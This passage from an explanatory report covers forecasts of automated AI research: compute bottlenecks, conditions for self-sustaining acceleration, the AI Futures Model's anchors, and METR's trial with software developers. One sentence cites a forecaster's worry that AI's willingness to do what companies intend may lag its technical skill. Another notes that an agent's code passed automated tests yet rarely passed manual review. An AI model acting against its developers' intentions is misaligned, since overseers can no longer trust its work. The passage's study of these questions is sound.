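Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. Suppose compute is 100 and algorithm quality is 50. Doubling quality to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more compute. If real algorithms behaved like this, a company with fixed hardware could keep improving its algorithms and gain little from them.

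The historical pattern may also have a more benign explanation, which Cunningham and colleagues give. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that suit small training runs when they could expect a much larger run the following year. A company with fixed compute would look for such methods, as university groups with few chips already do to some extent. No one has yet observed a leading company in that position, so we can't infer from the past bias towards large scale how strong the limit would be.

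### Labour, experiments and diminishing returns

Compute's role in forecasts has gradually grown. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra converted algorithmic progress into the equivalent of extra training compute and estimated when the total would be enough for human-level AI. Later models by Tom Davidson and by Epoch AI divided software and hardware research into many tasks, so that automating some of them would speed up the rest of the process.

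Most current models describe software research with a production function, as Kwa's does for research labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard form:

```
rate of software improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ
```

A is the efficiency of the company's current software, K is experiment compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and θ is a constant that sets the scale. F combines compute and labour into a single quantity, research effort.

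The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ equals 1, constant effort produces constant percentage growth. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find. For example, if φ is 0.5 and effort stays constant, percentage growth halves by the time software is four times as efficient.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes as researchers stepping on one another's toes. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort makes progress about 1.5x as fast.

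The dispute over compute is mostly about F. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a lack of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour adds less and less until more compute is added. A σ of exactly 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas form, which the square-root rule in the first section uses.

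Here is what happens to research effort if compute stays fixed, labour grows, and the two start with equal weight:

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10x labour | Effort with 100x labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.0x | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 0.89 | 2.9x | 7.3x | about 325x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x | no limit |

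Compute and labour can be complements to very different degrees. With an elasticity of 0.5, compute prevents nearly all further gains once labour has grown tenfold. With 0.89, the limit is so far away that it would hardly affect the first years of automated research.

Some models leave labour out. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes algorithmic progress depend on experiment compute and on how hard ideas have become to find. Given the steady exponential trends of recent years, its model implies that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Halving compute growth would then halve the growth of time horizons, because software progress would slow as well. Under AI 2027's averaging rule, the same halving would slow overall progress by only a quarter.

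Compute can also affect how much of the research AI can do. In the simpler timelines model that METR published in February 2026, the share of research tasks that AI can automate rises with effective compute. Without compute growth, software would have to improve by a factor of 4.5 to 67 to raise that share from 50% to 73%. At the model's starting rate of fivefold a year, that would take between 11 months and 2.6 years. Compute growth would shorten these times. METR describes the model's parameters as mostly educated guesses.

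### Estimates from company spending

Whitfill and Wu worked out what the elasticity means for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which software improves explosively while hardware stays fixed. They suppose that AI can fully replace human researchers, so that better software allows the company to run more AI researchers on the same chips. Whether growth then speeds up depends on the following conditions, in which γ is the weight of compute in research effort. The last two columns apply them to invented values, with φ at 0.5, λ at 0.8 and γ at 0.5:

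| Labour and compute | Condition for an explosion | Left side in the example | Long-run growth after each doubling of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | φ > 1 | 0.5 | 29% slower |
| Cobb-Douglas | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.9 | 7% slower |
| Substitutes | φ + λ > 1 | 1.3 | 23% faster |

The same returns to research can therefore produce an explosion or a slowdown, depending on the elasticity. If labour and compute are complements, an explosion requires φ to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because software would then grow explosively even with a constant number of human researchers.

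The elasticity estimate is based on how companies responded to changing prices. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers and a company raises its compute per researcher by more than 1%, the two are substitutes. The data consist of 27 yearly observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58 when they measured compute as an amount of computing power, which makes the two strong substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the company's largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and compute perfect complements.

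The estimates differ because computing power became much cheaper while frontier models became much larger. The price of a calculation fell relative to the cost of researchers, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose because each one needed so much more compute. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. That looks like substitution of compute for researchers if compute is priced per calculation, and like a bottleneck if it is priced per experiment.

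Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, nine times the share used by final training runs. A constant error in this ratio would matter little, but Whitfill and Wu warn that a changing ratio could badly distort the near-frontier result. The near-frontier version also uses training compute to help explain a quantity that is itself calculated from training compute, so its very close fit to the data is little evidence that it is right.

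The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar across several checks, but calculating compute prices another way reduces the estimate to 0.89. Under their own conditions, a value below 1 makes an explosion implausible, though with a standard error of 0.10 the true value could easily be 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The Cunningham paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with seven others, calls the findings inconclusive.

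### The dispute over compute bottlenecks

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-only acceleration could continue beyond about a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, expect it to continue through several tenfold improvements.

Davidson and colleagues simulate a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold while compute stays the same. They guess that software progress would at first be 8 times as fast as in 2020–2024, within a range of 2 to 32. They give about a 60% chance that the acceleration that follows would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time. They count software as half of past progress, as AI 2027 did,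 so three years of overall progress means six years of software progress.

Their model uses the Cobb-Douglas form, which sets no fixed limit on what labour can achieve. With their median parameters, 900 times as much labour gives 30 times the research effort and, after duplication, software progress about 7.7 times as fast. If the elasticity were 0.5, the same increase in labour would only double research effort, and software progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. Most of their initial speed-up therefore depends on the Cobb-Douglas assumption, which Erdil and Barnett's side disputes.

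Davidson and colleagues also need a value for diminishing returns. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers, and adjust it to a median of 1.2 for AI software in general, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Progress keeps speeding up only if the value is above 1, and their median is close to that threshold. The value falls as software nears its physical limits, and in the median simulation progress starts to slow after training efficiency has improved by a few factors of ten.

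The case for substitution is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can design each test more carefully, drop weak ideas before running them, and learn more from small models. Sceptics reply that researchers still have to find out whether an idea works at full scale. In Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version, more efficient software doesn't let the company run more near-frontier experiments, because it makes experiments and frontier models more powerful by the same proportion.

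The compute bottleneck therefore depends heavily on how well AI can extrapolate from small experiments. If a researcher can learn about a frontier model from a run a thousandth of its size, the same chips support a thousand times as many useful experiments. Human researchers already extrapolate this way, and a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions. AI would ease the bottleneck if it could extrapolate from smaller runs than people can, which is part of what Kokotajlo and Lifland mean by research taste.

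We can't learn much from past data about whether a shortage of compute would limit automated research. Staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year while the total stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold, so researchers and compute became more plentiful together. Automated research would provide hundreds of times as much labour with almost the same compute, and no company has tried anything like that. The sceptics have a good reason to expect a bottleneck, but no reliable estimate of where it would begin. Davidson and colleagues' range of 2 to 32 includes a fairly severe bottleneck.

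### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI will cause self-sustaining acceleration, which they define as progress that keeps getting faster without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. An intelligence explosion is a stronger condition, in which capabilities approach infinity in finite time. Full automation of research guarantees neither, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

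They break the feedback into three effects and measure each as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The effects multiply, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

```
software gained from research effort
  × research effort gained from AI capability
  × AI capability gained from software  >  1
```

The top line, the return to research, already allows for ideas getting harder to find. In Whitfill and Wu's notation it is λ / (1 − φ). If progress has been steady, it also equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it without knowing λ or φ.

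*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, an improvement leads to larger improvements in later generations of AI, and when it is below 1, the effects fade. A company could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration. It could also progress rapidly while below 1, for instance by buying more chips.

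The condition in the Cunningham paper applies to one moment. If compute and labour are complements, the middle effect shrinks as AI labour becomes plentiful and experiments become scarce. A shortage of compute for running the AI researchers themselves would also shrink it. The acceleration could also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two procedures each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that procedure free, overall efficiency doubles once and then stops rising. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

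They also allow compute to grow in response to AI progress, whereas AI 2027's code sets its growth rate to 1 in advance. More capable models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for the chips used to develop still more capable models. This feedback loop can sustain an acceleration that software feedback alone would not. Cunningham and colleagues leave it out of their numerical estimate, partly because they expect the wider economic loops to work more slowly.

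### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experiment compute have each roughly tripled every year. They measure the effect of software on capability using the ECI. Across past models, each doubling of training compute added about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of software efficiency does the same.

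This leaves the effect of capability on research effort, for which they found almost no evidence. They therefore calculated how large it would have to be for software progress not to slow down, and got about 15% more research effort for each additional ECI point. At that rate, the 4.5 points from one doubling of software roughly double research effort, which is just enough to keep the next doubling from taking longer. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it from Opus 4.7 would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

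They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Staff at Anthropic later reported that they were about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

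The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on self-reports, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely exaggerated, and the staff were describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also assumes that a gain in people's productivity raises research effort equally, although much of that effort is compute. If labour accounts for a third of the cost of research, as one estimate of model training costs suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort only about 1.6x in the Cobb-Douglas form, and the increase per point is about 3%.

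But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average gain would still be 9% a point, but the recent gain would be about 19% a point, above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that include one of tenfold a year for the whole training process. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and effort may well be growing faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

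The inputs are too uncertain for the calibration to establish which side of the threshold a company is on. Its main use is to show which measurements would settle the question. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What companies could measure

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish without revealing much about their methods. The most important gaps are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI systems, and how much AI contributes to technical advances. Almost no public figures exist for spending on AI systems that do research, and estimates of training compute for individual models have been poor since 2024.

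To settle the dispute over substitution, a company could randomly give some teams more researchers and others more experiment compute, then compare their progress. This would be expensive, though using AI labour instead of extra human researchers would reduce the cost. A cheaper option would be to ask the company's research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, and both. If they expected little from either increase alone but a lot from the two together, that would suggest a bottleneck, though the evidence would only be their opinions.

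## The AI Futures Model and coding uplift

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both of AI 2027's models with the AI Futures Model. Like the models in the previous section, it treats labour and experiment compute as inputs to software research and allows for ideas getting harder to find. It calculates a progress multiplier at every point in time from AI's capabilities and the company's resources, rather than taking a hand-picked multiplier for each milestone.

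The model still requires forecasters to estimate how capable AI must be to do all the coding. In December they based this estimate on time horizons. By August 2026 they preferred to base it on coding uplift, which is closer to what the model forecasts but harder to measure.

### Three stages

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). The AI Futures Project defines it as AI systems that, if a company had them today, could get as much coding done as the company's human coders would without AI. The systems would have to do this with 5% of the company's compute and no human coders.

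In the second stage, AI acquires research taste until it matches the best human researcher and becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). This definition of SAR is less demanding than AI 2027's, which also requires the AI to be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The length of the stage depends on how good AI's taste is when the AC arrives, how quickly it improves, and how much research speeds up when coding is faster but experiments still need compute.

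The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, but ideas also get harder to find. If the gains from taste outweigh that difficulty, each doubling of the progress multiplier takes less time than the one before, even with no extra compute. With Lifland's median parameters they don't, and each doubling takes about 20% longer. In 38% of his simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. Growing compute also speeds up progress, so takeoff can be quick even if the gains from taste aren't enough to shorten the doublings on their own. Lifland's simulations went from AC to superintelligence within a year 26% of the time and within three years 43%.

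### How human and AI coders combine

The model divides coding into many tasks of different difficulty. As effective compute grows, the share that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The modellers set the curve to level off at 105%, so that AI can do all the tasks at some finite level of capability. The company moves its people to the tasks that AI can't yet do, and AI keeps getting more efficient at the rest.

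In the model, easy code is a poor substitute for hard code, with an elasticity of substitution of about a third. Adding coders also has diminishing returns, because coding speed rises roughly with the square root of their number. AI help equivalent to having four times as many coders therefore makes coding about twice as fast.

A simplified version shows what this implies. Suppose AI can supply unlimited labour for every task it is able to do, and people divide their time among the others:

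| Share of coding tasks AI can do | Equivalent number of coders | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8x | 1.7x |
| 60% | 4x | 2x |
| 90% | 32x | 5.6x |
| 98% | 350x | 19x |
| 99% | 1,000x | 32x |

Increasing the share of tasks automated from 60% to 90% raises coding uplift from 2x to 5.6x, and increasing it to 99% raises uplift to 32x. In the actual model, AI has limited compute, so a given uplift requires automating a somewhat larger share of tasks.

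The model then combines coding labour with experiment compute. The median elasticity between them is about 0.87, close to the 0.89 in the previous section's table, which gave a very high ceiling on research effort. The modellers are extremely unsure how much faster research would go with unlimited coding labour, and their 90% interval runs from 2x to 201x. Finally, the model multiplies the result by research taste to get research effort.

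### Why coding automation moved three to five years later

With Lifland's median parameters, AI 2027's time-horizon method put the Superhuman Coder (SC) in January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially and in September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The new model puts it in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the larger gap, of about five years, as follows:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
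|---|---|
| Less effect from AI research help before the SC | 2 years |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to research | 1 year |

The two years in the first row have two causes. One is diminishing returns, which the April 2025 model had unintentionally left out. In that model, a permanent doubling of research speed made software efficiency grow twice as fast forever, whereas in the new one growth drifts back towards its old rate. If φ is 0.5, as in the earlier example, and research effort was already growing steadily, a permanent doubling of effort eventually leaves software four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, and the ratio then stops growing.

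The other cause is that the new model gives much lower multipliers between the present value and the SC's. About half of that difference comes from the bug that Lifland and Jurkovic reported. The rest comes from the April model's method of interpolation, which was more optimistic than the new model even when coded correctly.

Time horizons at an 80% success rate had grown more slowly than Lifland's earlier parameters predicted, which added 0.6 years. The project acknowledges that its modelling improvements changed its views more than anything it had observed since April. This supports titotal's complaint that the old forecast was weakly justified, though the new model had no measured multiplier either.

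### The time-horizon anchor

To estimate when an AC will arrive, the December model's forecasters first extend the trend in METR's time horizons. They then guess how long an AC's time horizon would be and convert that into the effective compute needed to reach it. The rest of the model calculates when a company will have that much effective compute, allowing for slower compute growth and for AI's help with research.

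Very little evidence supports the guess in the second step. Kokotajlo asked whether an AC would need a horizon of one month at 80% success or one of 100 years. Getting from the first to the second takes a little over ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years even at the recent pace of about four months per doubling. Lifland's median requirement was about 125 years, but Kokotajlo thought that was too long and chose a lower one.

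The shape of the trend matters even more. Kokotajlo's parameters gave an AC in 2029 with superexponential growth and in 2034 with exponential growth. When METR presented its simpler timelines model, it noted that changing the superexponential growth parameter alone could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. METR's model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and leaves out time horizons.

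Kokotajlo also had reservations about METR's measurements. METR seems to have timed more skilled people on the longer tasks, which makes short and long horizons hard to compare. Because of the way METR fits its curve, a model that improves on some tasks can still end up with a shorter time horizon. He would have preferred to extend a trend in coding uplift, based on a good study every six months, but nobody had produced such studies.

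The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still relied mainly on time horizons. It moved Kokotajlo's median for the AC from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. This reversed part of December's delay. Unlike that delay, the change was based on evidence, because coding agents had improved faster over the preceding months than the forecasters had expected.

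### Extrapolating coding uplift

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to locate the AC. The method it prefers assumes that AI's contribution, measured as coding uplift minus 1, grows exponentially, as in the intended version of AI 2027's speed-up formula. If uplift is 2x now, successive doublings of AI's contribution raise it to 3x, 5x, 9x and 17x.

The project presents a simple version with three inputs. In Kokotajlo's median estimates, uplift is 2x in August 2026, uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and an AC arrives when uplift reaches 20x.

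Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between very different figures. He treats 1.04x as roughly the lowest plausible value, because a METR trial with software developers found 1.04x to 1.2x, and METR thought its way of recruiting participants had biased the result downwards. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave much higher estimates, with a geometric mean of 4x. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had privately estimated a labour uplift of 1.7x, and Kokotajlo presumes the figure for coding alone would be higher.

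The estimate of the doubling time starts from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus one, grew twelvefold from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of Anthropic's usual trend on the AECI. Kokotajlo adjusted for this by treating the model as if it had arrived when the trend would have reached its level, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. He then settled on five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

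Kokotajlo acknowledges that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, so he set the 2x figure well below their answers. He points out that the overestimate doesn't affect the doubling time if staff exaggerate AI's contribution by the same factor in both surveys.

These two inputs are fairly consistent with each other. If uplift was 1.25x in September 2025 and 2x in August 2026, AI's contribution (the uplift above 1x) doubled twice in eleven months, or once every 5.5 months. But this doubling time is sensitive to small errors in the first figure. If uplift in September 2025 was only 1.1x, AI's contribution doubled about 3.3 times over the same period, or once every 3.3 months.

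The full model gives 32x for an AC in the median case. The project lowered this to 20x because the full model doesn't allow for using AI on coding tasks that people do more efficiently.

With these inputs, AI's contribution has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which puts the AC in spring 2028. The table changes one input at a time:

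| Inputs | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 8 months | 4.2 | 34 | June 2029 |
| AC at 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
| AC at 100x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |

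Raising the uplift needed for an AC from 20x to 32x adds less than four months to the forecast, and raising it to 100x adds only a year. The doubling time matters more, because every step of the forecast scales with it. Present uplift also matters a lot when it is close to 1. AI's contribution (the speed-up beyond 1x) is five times as large at 2x as at 1.2x, and the difference moves the forecast by a year.

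Someone who distrusts the surveys may want to change both inputs. If uplift is 1.2x and AI's contribution doubles every eight months, the AC arrives around the end of 2030, which differs from Kokotajlo's result by more than two and a half years with the same formula and threshold. Neither input is far-fetched, since 1.2x is the top of METR's range and no one has measured the doubling time outside the surveys.

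Researchers can soon check the formula's predictions. With Kokotajlo's inputs, coding uplift should reach 3x in January 2027 and 5x in June. With a starting uplift of 1.2x and the same doubling time, it should reach 1.4x in January and 1.8x in June. A good trial at a leading company could distinguish between these two forecasts.

The full model uses the same two measurements, present uplift and its doubling time, to work out how the share of automated coding rises with capability. It then finds the capability level at which AI can do all the coding. Well below that level, uplift minus 1 grows almost exponentially in the model, but its doubling time shortens as AI automates the last tasks. The model also allows for changes in the growth of compute and staff.

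A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's update quoted the project's website as giving a median AC date of October 2027 with Kokotajlo's uplift inputs. The 80% interval ran from November 2026 to May 2031. The median is about seven months earlier than the date from the simple calculation, even though the full model typically requires a higher uplift.

### From a large uplift to no human coders

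Another reader of the update questioned the connection between coding uplift and the AC, because uplift measures how much faster engineers work with AI, while an AC has to work without engineers. If engineers still do one small but essential part of the job, AI could make them 50 times as fast and yet produce nothing useful alone. On this view, forecasters should look for evidence of AI working independently and give it much more weight than speed-ups.

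Someone in the discussion replied that AI is taking over coding work gradually, so a larger uplift means less is left for people to do. The reader agreed that the two probably go together to some degree, but thought the threshold could be too high or too low. Managers might start asking AI directly for finished software well before engineers reach 32x, or the best engineers might go far beyond 32x before any manager could do without them.

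The objection concerns a real assumption. In the simplified table above, people still do nearly 2% of coding tasks when uplift is 20x. Whether AI takes over those tasks soon afterwards depends on the curve levelling off at 105%. The modellers chose that curve because they find it unrealistic that people would always keep an advantage at some important tasks. In METR's simpler model, the curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so uplift can rise without limit and an AC in the strict sense never arrives.

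This matters little to the forecast if the last tasks are only harder versions of the earlier ones, since moving the threshold to 100x adds only a year, but it matters much more if they are a different kind of task. Brendan Halstead, who contributed his own forecast to the August update, says trust could become the bottleneck. AI's technical skill may improve faster than its judgment about what is true or its willingness to do what companies intend. These problems have already reduced uplift, so the existing trend partly reflects them. But if technical skill does improve faster, they would become the main obstacle and the trend would slow.

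### The revenue anchor and the weighting

The third anchor uses the revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, annualized revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, roughly the index's current yearly gain. The forecasters extend this relationship and guess what the leading company would earn when it first had an AC. Because they link revenue to capability instead of to the calendar, the forecast can change if compute growth slows or AI speeds up research.

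They expect revenue growth to slow soon, so their median for the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. At those rates, a tenfold error in the guess about revenue at AC would shift the date by 14 to 17 months. An error that large is easy to imagine, because the definition of an AC doesn't include how much money it makes.

The AI Futures Project notes that revenue also depends on how much compute a company devotes to customers and on its profit margins. Readers of the update also cautioned that competition among several companies with similar models could drive down the revenue from a very capable AI, while pilot projects and deals financed by suppliers could raise revenue without any improvement in capabilities.

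The project runs the model separately with each anchor and combines the results in a weighted mixture, with each forecaster choosing the weights. Uplift gets the most weight, about half in Kokotajlo's case. It has a clearer threshold than the other two, and the forecasters expect it to follow a plain exponential more closely than time horizons do. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and both are more closely related to coding than revenue is.

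The mixture preserves the uncertainty within each anchor, and disagreement between anchors would widen the range further. But it cannot include errors shared by all three anchors, and the forecasters adjust for some of those by hand. Halstead lowers the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. All the forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out government intervention and deliberate pauses.

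### Waiting for a training run

The August version also simulates the leading company's training run, which adds the delay between finding a better algorithm and having a better model. Previously, the simulated gain was immediate.

If training takes three months and software efficiency doubles every six months, a newly finished model is half a doubling behind the company's best methods. If efficiency doubles every month instead, the model is three doublings behind, a factor of eight. The delay hardly matters at today's pace but considerably slows a fast takeoff, when the next round of research depends on having the better AI. The AI Futures Project found that including this delay in its model makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

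Halstead suspects that the model still omits other delays of this kind, since real research has many more steps. In his own forecast, he gives a 25% chance that such delays will put at least six months between AC and an AI that matches top experts in nearly all cognitive work.

A second correction addresses the double counting that titotal had objected to in AI 2027's model. The December model calibrated the relationship between effective compute and time horizons as if people alone had produced recent progress. It therefore underestimated how much effective compute had grown, and how much was needed for a given gain in time horizon. When its forecast then included AI's help, it predicted those gains too early. The error was small when AI contributed little and grew as AI contributed more.

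Lifland revised his estimates for research taste in the other direction after unpublished results from a group called P-Zero Research suggested that AI's taste was improving faster than the forecasters had thought. He raised his parameter for the speed of improvement from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of the difference between a top and a median researcher from 3.7x to 4x.

### Does agreement between the anchors support the result?

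Kokotajlo was struck that the three anchors gave him "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied, so he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. He also cited a fourth estimate, from comparing events with AI 2027, which gave similar dates.

The anchors use different data. Time horizons come from test tasks, revenue from customers, and uplift from trials and surveys. If the time horizons were misleading because companies had trained their models for that kind of task, or if the survey answers were inflated, there would be no reason to expect the other anchors to be wrong by the same amount. Their agreement is therefore some evidence against a large error in any one of them.

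But each anchor also contains guesses that can move its date by a year or more, and the same person made them all. Kokotajlo had already published a median of mid-2028. This could have influenced his guesses even without any arithmetic, because he had worked with the model for months and knew which parameters lead to early dates. The project admits that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Lifland, however, saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

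The three anchors also depend on the same forecasts of compute, staff and research progress. Each anchor supplies the capability level at which an AC arrives, and the model uses those forecasts to turn that level into a date. If compute grows more slowly than forecast, all three dates are too early.

They also depend on the same recent period. Coding agents improved rapidly in 2025 and 2026, which lengthened time horizons, increased Anthropic's revenue and made its engineers faster. In December, Kokotajlo thought much of the acceleration since 2024 probably came from companies scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and that they could not keep scaling it up at that pace. If he was right, all three trends could slow together.

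The differences between forecasters suggest that a forecast may depend more on who chooses the parameters than on the anchor. In April, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the AC were two years apart, although they used the same model and had discussed the evidence at length. In August, Lifland acknowledged that the gap between their forecasts for a later milestone, an AI that matches top experts, had stayed about the same.

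The simpler model from METR is perhaps the closest thing to an outside check. It gives a median of late 2032 for automating 99% of AI research, which is a more demanding milestone than an AC because it covers more than coding. That date is compatible with coding being automated several years earlier. But Kwa, who wrote the model, took his parameter ranges partly from existing timelines models and partly from informally asking people, so it relies on some of the same opinions. He also thought it impossible to test the model against the past, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

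The agreement made Kokotajlo only slightly more confident, which is about as much as it justifies. A better test would have a different forecaster set the parameters for each anchor without seeing the other results. Better measurements of present uplift and its growth would help more, since those two inputs account for most of the spread in the uplift forecast.

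## Randomized trials with software developers

Randomized trials are the most direct way to check estimates of how much AI speeds up coding, such as Kokotajlo's 2x. Results so far range from slowing developers down to more than doubling their speed, depending on the work and the tools. The best-known trial has become hard to repeat because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

### The 2025 slowdown

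In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) reported a trial that METR began in February 2025. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they knew well. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tools they wanted, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Defining the tasks in advance mattered because AI can inflate other measures of output, for instance by producing longer code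 that does the same job.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. By chance, the first group contained slightly harder tasks, so Becker and colleagues used the developers' own forecasts to correct for difficulty:

```
log(time) = α + β × AI_allowed + δ × log(forecast time without AI)
```

`AI_allowed` is 1 or 0, so β measures the effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast. Before the correction, tasks took 34% longer on average with AI. After it, they took 19% longer (95% interval: 2% to 39%), which is a coding uplift of 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x).

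Almost everyone had expected the opposite. Becker and colleagues also collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts:

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
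| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

Hours of practice barely changed the developers' estimates of their uplift from AI, and their final estimate was still about one and a half times the measured value. They were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, so their mistake was specifically about the effect of AI.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: overconfidence in AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. METR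 also ran an AI agent by itself on a few of the tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

Inexperience with the tools might explain the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more experience than that seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. Another developer later said they had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial, and when their tasks were combined with the first developer's, the gain fell to roughly zero. The trial had too few people to show how much skill with AI matters, and even the overall slowdown was only just statistically distinguishable from no effect.

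### The follow-up and the people it lost

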